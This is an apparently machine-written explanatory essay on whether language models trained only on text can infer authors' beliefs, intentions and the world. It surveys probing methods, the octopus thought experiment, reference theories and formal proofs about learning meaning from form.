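# Can a language model trained only on text infer its authors' beliefs and the world they wrote about?

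## What a text-only model is given and what it would have to infer

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers build one by training it to predict how documents continue, using enormous collections of web pages, books, reviews and other text. People wrote most of these documents, but the files contain only their words. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much a model can infer from those words about the writers' situations, beliefs and desires.

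The optimistic answer now appears in textbooks such as *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), which describes a model as learning about language and the world by predicting text. Sceptics argue that a program that has only processed words has no way to learn what the words refer to or what the people who chose them were thinking.

### Next-token prediction

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words; "jumps" may be one token or two, "jump" and "s". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which should put its highest probability on "jumps" when given "The quick brown fox". Training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the document. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that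 token. At p = 0.5 the penalty is one bit, and at p = 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits. Training then adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce the average penalty over the whole corpus, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out formally.

This penalty is lowest when the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text match how often those continuations actually occur. It depends only on the text, so the penalty for failing to predict a sentence is the same whether the sentence is true or false.

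Developers call this stage pre-training. The leading systems are then also trained on images, on human ratings of answers, and on the results of actions such as running a program. These later signals carry information that documents do not. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, think the original question therefore "grows sharper rather than moot", and that seems right. If a deployed chatbot represents what its user believes, we still need to find out whether it learned this from documents or from human ratings. The question here is what documents alone contribute, so the relevant system is a text-only model, trained by next-token prediction on documents with no images, feedback or actions.

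### How a corpus comes about

Cheng and Cotterell use an example from Wittgenstein to show what text leaves out. A builder shouts "Slab!" to a coworker, who can see the half-finished wall and understands that he should bring a slab. A transcript would record only the word. Children learn language while seeing the situation in which it is used, including the speaker's face and what happens next.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a more exact account of the gap. He adapts the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed to describe how agents act. The world is in one of a set of states, S. An author has a belief B about which state that is, for instance a probability for each possible state, and desires D, which rank the states the author would like to bring about. A corpus then arises in three steps:

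1. A population of authors supplies someone with beliefs B and desires D, with probability p(B, D).
2. That author forms a communicative intention I, something the reader is to take from the text, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The author puts the intention into words, the utterance U, with probability p(U | I).

The training data contain only the output of the last step. Statisticians call its distribution a marginal distribution, because one obtains it by adding up over everything unobserved:

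p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I), summed over all B, D and I.

Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of utterances. He grants that his account simplifies how text is produced. Moods shape text too, not only beliefs, some text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and software generates some of it automatically.

The formula does not include the state of the world, S, which affects the text only through what authors observed and came to believe. Those beliefs shape authors' intentions, which in turn shape their words. Something can go wrong at each step, since people misobserve, lie, joke and write badly.

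### The argument and its disputed premise

With these terms the sceptical argument is short.

1. In training, a text-only model receives utterances U and nothing else.
2. Many different combinations of belief, intention and world could have produced the same U.
3. So training on U cannot settle which combination holds.

The first premise is true by definition. The dispute is about premise 2, because "the same U" can mean two things. If U is a single sentence, the premise is obviously true, but the conclusion does not follow, since models train on vast numbers of whole documents. If U is the entire distribution of text, the conclusion does follow, but the premise becomes the very strong claim that two populations of authors could hold different beliefs, or live in different worlds, and still write exactly the same things with exactly the same frequencies. Anyone who rejects the argument expects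 different beliefs or worlds to produce differences in the text.

Three authors might write "The bowling ball will hit the ground first" for different reasons. One is describing a drop in a vacuum chamber and is mistaken. Another is a teacher writing a wrong option for a quiz. The third is describing a ball and a leaf dropped from a balcony, and is right. A model trained on isolated sentences could learn how often this one occurs, but that frequency would not show how many of the uses came from each kind of author. In full documents, the sentence is followed by different text in each case. The mistaken author explains that gravity pulls harder on heavy things, the teacher moves on to option (b), and the third author mentions the air. To predict these continuations well, a model has to respond to whatever in the earlier text distinguishes the three authors.

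Andreas makes the same point with another example. A model that has to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" must infer something about what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare. The model needs some internal state that varies with the author's belief and affects the prediction, but it doesn't need a concept of belief.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2023 interview that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from the results of their own actions), rejected this view in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said language models can "predict what a person would say" but cannot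 predict what will happen. Neither man offered a proof. Sutskever's claim depends heavily on how well the model predicts. Real training stops short of perfect prediction, and a simple shortcut may predict the text nearly as accurately as a model of the author would. Sutton's distinction applies most clearly to opinion and small talk. It is less clear for records of events, such as a weather log, where predicting the next entry means predicting what the weather did next, apart from the author's errors.

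Some hidden causes cannot be identified from their effects. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for goals. It considers an observer who knows everything a person would do in every situation and tries to split that behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not help much. For any sensible account of a person, there is an about equally simple one in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. More data would not show which account is right, because the observer already has all the data.

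Writing is behaviour too, so the result casts doubt on any attempt to infer desires from a corpus, though how much doubt is less clear. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's irrationality, and infer that people share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. A corpus contains many such judgements, so a text-only model could learn the shared assumptions from patterns in how people write. It could then attribute goals much as people do, even though nothing in the behaviour itself justifies the attribution.

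A latent variable, meaning an unobserved cause of the data, is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, at least up to some stated equivalence. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) treats non-identifiability as the normal case for language, because with a generator as flexible as a modern language model, many different hidden-variable accounts yield the same distribution of text. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical model, a slight change in the distribution of a hidden trait can exactly cancel a small change in the parameter linking that trait to the data. That theorem rules out exact recovery, but it leaves open whether one could recover the trait closely enough for most purposes, which a sceptic about text also needs to rule out.

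The argument therefore works for some hidden causes but not for others. We can't tell which from its general form, so we have to consider each cause separately.

### Intention, belief and world

Suppose a student writes, "In a vacuum, a bowling ball falls faster than a leaf." The student wants the reader to understand that the ball falls faster, and believes it, but the two actually fall at the same rate. A model could infer what the student meant from the sentence alone. To infer what the student believes, it would also have to judge that the student is sincere and not, say, trying to trick a classmate. It would have to compare the sentence with texts by better-informed authors to infer how the objects actually fall.

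People who argue about whether language models "understand" often fail to distinguish these three targets. For example, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus tapping an undersea cable, and they argue that it would miss both what the speakers intend and the world they talk about. Success on one target is weak evidence of success on the others, since a model could track every author's opinions correctly without inferring which opinions are right.

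Andreas gives an example of an early model distinguishing a character's belief from fact. He gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model continued it with Pat predicting that both would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. This is a good illustration but a weak test, because each result is a single sample and the model came from OpenAI's work on training with human feedback, so its behavior can't be attributed to the documents alone.

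Larger behavioural tests have a different limitation, which is that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) recounts that Michal Kosinski found GPT-3 matched nine-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs, but performance fell when Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. Such stories almost certainly occur in the training data. Later models make fewer of these mistakes, but the limitation remains, so much of the evidence comes from studying the models' internals.

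### Probes and interventions

Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then cause what the model writes. Each claim needs its own method of testing.

Researchers test for the representation with a probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. To look for an author's belief about falling objects, a researcher would collect passages, label each by what its author believes, run them through the model and record the activations h at some layer. The researcher would then train a small classifier to predict the label from h, usually a linear one that computes a weighted sum Wh + b, and test it on passages that weren't used in training. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, success shows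 only that one can decode the property from the activations, and the model may never use it. Failure also proves little, because the activations may contain the information in a form too complicated for the probe.

Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

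The usual safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several studies in which probes extracted considerable information even from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports figures from a related search for readable features in activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mistral 7B scored 0.84 after training and 0.68 with random weights, and Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 and 0.61. Random networks beat guessing because the vectors that represent the input tokens keep some of their similarities as they pass through the random layers, so a score of 0.68 from the trained Mistral would not have been evidence of learning.

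What a comparison between trained and randomised networks shows depends on the measure used. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. It found that features from randomised networks often received interpretability scores close to those from trained ones. But the features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while the later layers of the trained networks had features less tied to single tokens.

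A probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations, and comparison with an untrained network does not rule this out. To test for it, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the probe on those labels, which it could only memorise. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one, which they call selectivity, indicates how much the activations contributed. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than more powerful probes with similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

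To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. To delete a property that the probe reads along a direction w, for example, they subtract the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / w·w) w, and run the rest of the model. If the predictions get worse in the expected way, the model was probably using the property. Belinkov describes experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property that a probe could read easily did not always do much harm to the model's predictions. If the predictions don't change, though, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and if they do get worse, the deletion may have removed something else along with its target.

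The other way is to transplant activations from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. The researcher then runs "The capital of Germany is" and overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depends on.

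Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, require three things of a pattern of activation before they say it represents something. It must carry the information, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be capable of being wrong. Probes address only the first condition, and interventions the second. Testing the third requires cases in which the pattern does not match the fact, and the choice of cases matters even more for the three targets. If every author in a sample was right about physics, a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones will separate what they believed from what they disbelieved equally well, and an intervention along the probe's direction will not show which distinction it found. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs texts like the student's, which are sincere but wrong.

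## Thought experiments and philosophical arguments about learning from text

The best-known version of the sceptical argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They were responding to claims that BERT and GPT-2, the leading models of the time, "understood" text. They thought they could refute these claims without an experiment, because a system that has seen only form has no way to learn meaning.

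Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) that each link an expression e to a communicative intent i that a person can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent always concerns something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open, a bank balance or an imaginary world.

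Listeners do this in two steps. They start with an expression's conventional English meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, then combine it with the situation and with guesses about the speaker's state of mind. When someone says "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", "Napoleon" conventionally refers to a French emperor. The listener has to work out that the photographer wanted the speaker to pose with a hand inside the coat.

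Bender and Koller claim that text carries too little information for a model to learn either conventional meanings or intents. They also warn against confusing an intent with the facts, since speakers make mistakes and tell lies. Their argument is therefore about what authors intend to say. If it succeeds, a model trained only on text also seems unlikely to be able to infer what authors believe or what the world is like, because a reader normally infers both from what the author says.

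### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English at first but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

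O manages small talk well, because a friendly reply only has to fit with what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O can't build and test the catapult, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It has noticed that B used to praise similar messages, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon out of them, but O can't offer any useful help.

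Two well-known arguments preceded the octopus thought experiment. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. To people outside the room he seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that nothing in the room does. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words, and called it the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate it for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers). They ask whether a model's internal states and outputs can mean anything by themselves, or only through the people who interpret them.

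Searle assumed that his Chinese room would give perfect answers, so no conversation could count for or against his argument. Bender and Koller instead predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which makes their argument much easier to check.

Bender and Koller add two cases in which the missing information is easier to see. In one, a developer trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shows it a program's inputs and outputs, then asks it to run a program and report the result. In the other, a model gets English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the text to the photographs, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are absurdly unfair, and their point is that "what's missing from the training data" makes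 the tasks impossible.

### What the octopus lacks

O has several handicaps, and a language model doesn't share all of them. For one, O has read only the messages of two castaways, who wrote mostly about their daily lives. When the bear comes, A needs written advice, and someone who had never met a bear but had read a shelf of survival manuals could send something useful. A corpus taken from the web contains many such manuals.

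Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear example and got five useless continuations, one of which recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. When they had it complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this problem was beyond "any pure LM" because solving it requires interpreting words in an outside world, in this case arithmetic. That prediction was wrong. Two years later, *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems.

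The Java case has a similar weakness. GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what another piece should return, for instance that add(3, 5) should equal 8, so the corpus does contain inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that a developer would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret unit tests. It isn't clear why, since a model that has to predict the number after "add(3, 5) ==" will do better if it computes the sum, even if nobody has specifically trained it to recognise tests.

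Christopher Potts, a linguist, and Julian Michael, in *To Dissect an Octopus*, made a similar but more general reply, that ordinary text contains indirect evidence about meaning, especially in assertions. People usually assert what they believe, and they try not to contradict themselves. An author who writes that the kettle has boiled is unlikely to write in the next line that the water is cold, and a model can learn from many such passages which claims exclude one another. These passages are primarily evidence of what authors believe, and they are evidence about kettles only so far as those beliefs are true. How much a model could in principle recover from assertions is a mathematical question, and there are now both positive and negative proofs about it.

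O predicted the old conversations accurately, but it also fails when A says something unlike them, or out of distribution. Bender and Koller think more listening would not help, because people keep forming new intents and O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a learner without grounded meanings can only memorise. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that only memorises, now known as Blockhead, which looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not Blockheads. These models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training corpus. A model can also compute its answers from regularities that hold in new cases. Sceptics can still dispute whether those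 regularities concern the world or only the words people use about it.

However much O reads, it couldn't pick out the coconut if shown a coconut, a mango and a nail. A text-only model couldn't either, because it can't see the objects. This limit is real but narrow, and it doesn't show that O failed to understand that A was proud of the catapult and wanted an opinion on the design.

So the octopus thought experiment shows that some abilities need experience that text doesn't supply. It doesn't show that a system can learn nothing from text about what people mean, and Bender and Koller don't quite say that it does. They grant that whatever O learned reflects A's and B's intents, and that BERT had probably learned "something about meaning" in this sense. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much a system can learn about people's intents from text, which the thought experiment can't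 measure.

Bender and Koller also point to children, who learn language by paying attention to things together with other people. For example, Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a corpus contains, because a language model is trained on far more words than any child hears.

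The test that Bender and Koller proposed has not supported their view so far either. The octopus's deception is a weak form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its written answers, and models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of it. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, takes this as a sign that learning language from data works. Bender still disagrees, and Lupyan quotes a 2025 book in which she and Alex Hanna write that such models "only manipulate the form of language". Passing the test doesn't settle the question for text-only models, because chatbots have also had post-training, and Lupyan himself calls models without it lousy conversationalists.

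### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill, a psychologist and a researcher at DeepMind, reject the definition of meaning that the octopus story relies on. They argue that a word can't get its meaning from its connection to objects, since "justice" refers to no object and "perpetual motion machine" couldn't refer to one. Words for ordinary objects also pose a problem. A country could issue postage stamps that were made of clear glass, larger than a house, or available only online, and people would recognise them as stamps even if they had never considered such a thing. They know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

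On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each one separately, and people can reason with all three while knowing very little about what mass ultimately is. A model that assigns a high probability to the statement that people put stamps on letters has part of the concept of a stamp. O has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks the part about what coconuts look like.

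Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model should be able to recover relations among concepts from text because those relations produced the text, just as people could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of the speakers' intents into form, and conclude that reconstructing the intents from the messages is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill also call text a low-dimensional projection of thought, but reply that a projection sometimes preserves nearly everything.

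They have in mind a group of results from around 1980 called embedding theorems. We can record a single quantity x over time from a system with many moving parts, and describe each moment by a list of readings, (x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …), where τ is a fixed delay. Under fairly general conditions, if the lists are long enough, they trace a path with the same shape as the path of the whole system, apart from some stretching and bending. So although one reading gives very little information, a reading together with its history can be enough to reconstruct the rest of the system.

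The analogy is limited because the theorems are about one system that follows a fixed law, whereas a corpus comes from millions of people reacting to events that it may never mention. Piantadosi and Hill conclude only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could deduce about minds from text. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt confident optimism as well as the octopus argument.

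Work on translation provides better evidence. Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained models on two languages separately, with no dictionary or translated sentences, and could then match words between the languages. The method works because words for related things form similar patterns in both languages, so the patterns can be aligned. Bender and Koller say that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic can say the same of any task whose input and output are both text, but a sceptic who always does so no longer predicts that models will fail at such tasks.

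If words were related to each other much as the things they name are, a few known pairs of word and thing might be enough to match the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which models did something like this after a few examples. In the coconut example, a text-only model would then lack some information, but only a little.

Piantadosi and Hill list several things that models still lack, including knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also gives most reason for doubt about inferring desires, since it shows that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to determine their goals.

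### Reference through a speech community

Suppose some ants crossing a patch of sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use this example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* to argue that words can refer to things the speaker has never experienced. Luke has read one sentence about Peano, and it was false. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel, who fits the sentence's description. It refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This account is externalist, meaning that facts outside the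 speaker's head help determine what a word refers to.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for externalism. On an imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Even so, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has been talking about.

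A language model's training text has the same kind of history. The name "Peano" in its corpus traces back to Peano himself, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the name may still refer to him in the model's output, provided the model counts as a member of the speech community. They leave open whether it does. To support their argument, they describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to write sensible messages on it. They expect most people to accept that Izzy's words refer. His situation is very similar to the octopus's, yet it prompts the opposite intuition, perhaps because he is human and people answer him. This conflict is a reason not to put much weight on either intuition.

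Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, it doesn't follow that the model can infer anything from text about the world. Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him, and a model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model had learned nothing true about them. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves note that they ask only whether a model's words refer, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to.

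Critics have attacked the theory even as an account of reference. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that it works for a narrow class of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". It is much less clear what "democracy" would trace back to, or where "here" is when a language model produces it. They also hold that referring is something people do with words, and that models can't do it because they form no intentions. They prefer to say that a model's text about electrons is about electrons, but not that the model refers to them. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not in general ground its reference, even if the history of "water" helps to explain why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, draw the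 broadest conclusion. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, that models can't have those intentions, and that neither a speech community nor relations among concepts can substitute for them.

Even if all this is true, a model might still infer a great deal about the people who wrote its training text. Baggio and Murphy distinguish learning to model other people's communicative intentions from forming one's own. A model with no intentions of its own could still keep track of an author's.

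Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, and suppose it is as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. The two models could be identical inside, so if reference depends on history, examining their internals could not show which one's words refer. Inference differs because the patterns in Wikipedia come from what its authors saw and thought, so a model that has learned them can predict what similar authors will write next. The ant trails spell out English only by coincidence, so there is no reason to expect later trails to follow the same patterns.

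### Internal structure and structure in the world

A last reply to the octopus thought experiment is that a model may represent things in the world without direct contact with them, if the relations among its internal states match the relations among those things. Williams (2025) finds this idea incomplete in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

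A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, certain cells each become active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. But structural correspondences are easy to find. Distances among the activity patterns in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids.

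Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must depend on the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the outside ones. There is some evidence that models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", its output tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so it captured only part of the mechanism.

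The second condition is harder to meet because the way people use words has a structure that resembles the structure of the world. Suppose a model's states for colour words mirror the similarities among colours. The model may be exploiting a match with the colours themselves or with how often people use "turquoise" and "navy" in the same contexts. In the second case, the resemblance to real colours would be a side effect.

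### What people say and what will happen

Ilya Sutskever holds that good prediction requires understanding. He suggested to Patel that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to what an exceptionally wise person would do, even if no such person had ever existed. Richard Sutton disagrees and thinks that models learn only what people would say. He added that a language model has no goal in the world, so there is no right or wrong thing for it to say.

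Sutton and Williams are each partly right, as an example from Williams helps to show. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news travels slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A text-only model that answers "Warsaw" would correctly predict the next word even though the answer is false. The model has succeeded by the standard of its training, and Sutton is right to that extent. Williams thinks that training on human ratings changes the standard, because raters can mark an answer down for being false.

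But a training target doesn't determine how a model reaches it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to minimise errors in next-token prediction does nothing but predict tokens. Williams gives the example of a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. Knowing the facts would help, because the model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer towards the kind of mistake such a person would make. Sutskever has this sort of process in mind, and it would require the model to keep track of the facts and the author's beliefs separately.

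Sutskever makes the opposite leap when he infers what a model has learned from what would help it. The same model might go straight from "France" to "Paris" because the words often occur together, with no intermediate step that represents the actual capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière take a middle position in a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They say that in certain domains, training on prediction may select for internal states that track whatever generates the data. They also say that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't connect the model's words to the world merely because another part of the machine moves around in it.

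Williams concludes that training only on text does not in principle prevent a model from representing the real world, and that whether any text-only model does so is an open empirical question. He proposes a test using cases where the facts and common usage differ. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", the capital. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to more closely match either the true capitals or the word statistics, and see which change improves its text predictions more.

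Yida Chen and colleagues have carried out part of such a test. They pushed the activations of two models away from the real coordinates of a city named in the prompt, and the models became much worse at identifying the city's country. But they scored the answers against the facts, whereas Williams's standard for these models is how well they predict text. They also didn't run the same intervention on word statistics, so the result doesn't show which of the two structures the models were using.

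## Proofs that text leaves meaning partly undetermined

The octopus thought experiment relies on intuition, but two groups of researchers have proved mathematically that there are limits to recovering meaning from text. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) took up Bender and Koller's Java example and asked whether a learner could work out what programs mean from statements that two expressions are equal. Cheng and Cotterell asked how often any reader could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone.

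To support the sceptical argument, though, a proof must establish the strong claim that different beliefs or worlds could produce exactly the same distribution of text.

### Learning from assertions

Unit tests state that two expressions have the same value, and these statements are usually true because programmers expect their tests to pass. Merrill and colleagues give their learner something better than a corpus, which they call an assertion oracle. The learner can use it to check whether any two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ, meaning the rest of the program. The oracle returns 1 when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ and 0 otherwise, where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ.

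The learner can query the oracle many times about an expression, but it must eventually stop and store what it has found as a representation, μ(e). A second program, δ, takes two representations and a context and decides, without access to the oracle, whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single learner and a single δ get every case right, for every language in the class and every context.

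This is a weaker requirement than Bender and Koller's. The learner has to work out which expressions are equal, but it doesn't have to know what any of them refers to, so an octopus could pass without being able to recognise a coconut.

Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible whenever each expression has the same value everywhere it occurs, a property they call strong transparency. Sums have this property, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle on whether each one equals 2+6. The answer is no for 0 to 7 and yes for 8, so the learner stores the position of "8" in the list. A search for 4+4 stops at the same position, so δ only has to check whether two positions match. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

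No neural network works like this, and the search would take far too long for all but short expressions. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether next-token prediction could achieve something similar. They built logical formulas from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on lines stating that two formulas have the same value. No line said outright that a formula was true or false. Using a probe on the trained model's activations, they could tell whether two new formulas had the same value 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% for an untrained model. However, accuracy stayed at chance unless the corpus also contained lines stating that a formula equals itself.

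Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that some uses of "not" reversed the meaning of "true" or "false" elsewhere in the formula. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%, so dependence on context made the task harder but not impossible.

English depends on context too, partly because it has sentences about beliefs. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. The positive theorem therefore doesn't cover English. English might still be possible to emulate, since some languages that depend on context are easy to emulate, such as one with so few sentences that a learner can memorise them all.

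### A secret number

Merrill and colleagues then construct a class of languages for which emulation fails. Each language consists of short Python programs that use one extra symbol, which stands for a number m. This number is either a whole number or infinity, and it is the same in every program of the language, but no program shows its value. Each program contains an ordinary number n and defines a function, leq(), which returns True if n is less than m and False otherwise. The program then prints either leq() or True.

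To emulate such a language, a learner must be able to say for which n the expressions leq() and True have the same value. The proof shows that any learner can be caught out:

1. Suppose that m is infinite. Then leq() is True for every n, and the oracle always answers "same".
2. The learner has to stop after finitely many questions. Say it has tried n = 1, 10 and 1,000.
3. Now suppose that m is 1,001 instead. The oracle gives the same three answers, so the learner stops at the same point and stores the same representations.
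4. In a program with n = 5,000, leq() is True in the first language and False in the second. But δ has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

Whatever the largest number the learner tries, it fails in the same way if m is one larger. Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key because anyone who knows m can run every program in the language.

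This proof doesn't establish the strong claim that the sceptical argument depends on. The languages with m = ∞ and m = 1,001 produce different text overall, since every test with n above 1,000 comes out differently. But the learner can't tell whether it has looked far enough. Experience of the world wouldn't remove this difficulty, because running the programs would only show the learner the result for each n it tried, which the oracle already provides.

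### What the proof assumes

Emulation allows no errors. Suppose a learner checks every n up to 1,000, finds no difference and assumes that leq() is always True. It will make mistakes only in programs with a larger n. Cheng and Cotterell cite evidence that how often people mention a whole number n is roughly proportional to 1/n². If programs followed the same pattern, only about 0.06% of them would contain an n above 1,000. The learner fails by the proof's standard, but its mistakes would add very little to the next-token training loss, which is averaged over the corpus. Merrill and colleagues leave open what would happen under a definition that tolerates errors or uses probabilities.

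The proof also depends on m possibly being infinite and on n having no upper limit. If m had to be finite, a learner could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until leq() returned False, which would always happen eventually. If no program contained an n above a million, the learner could find all it needed to know about m in about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

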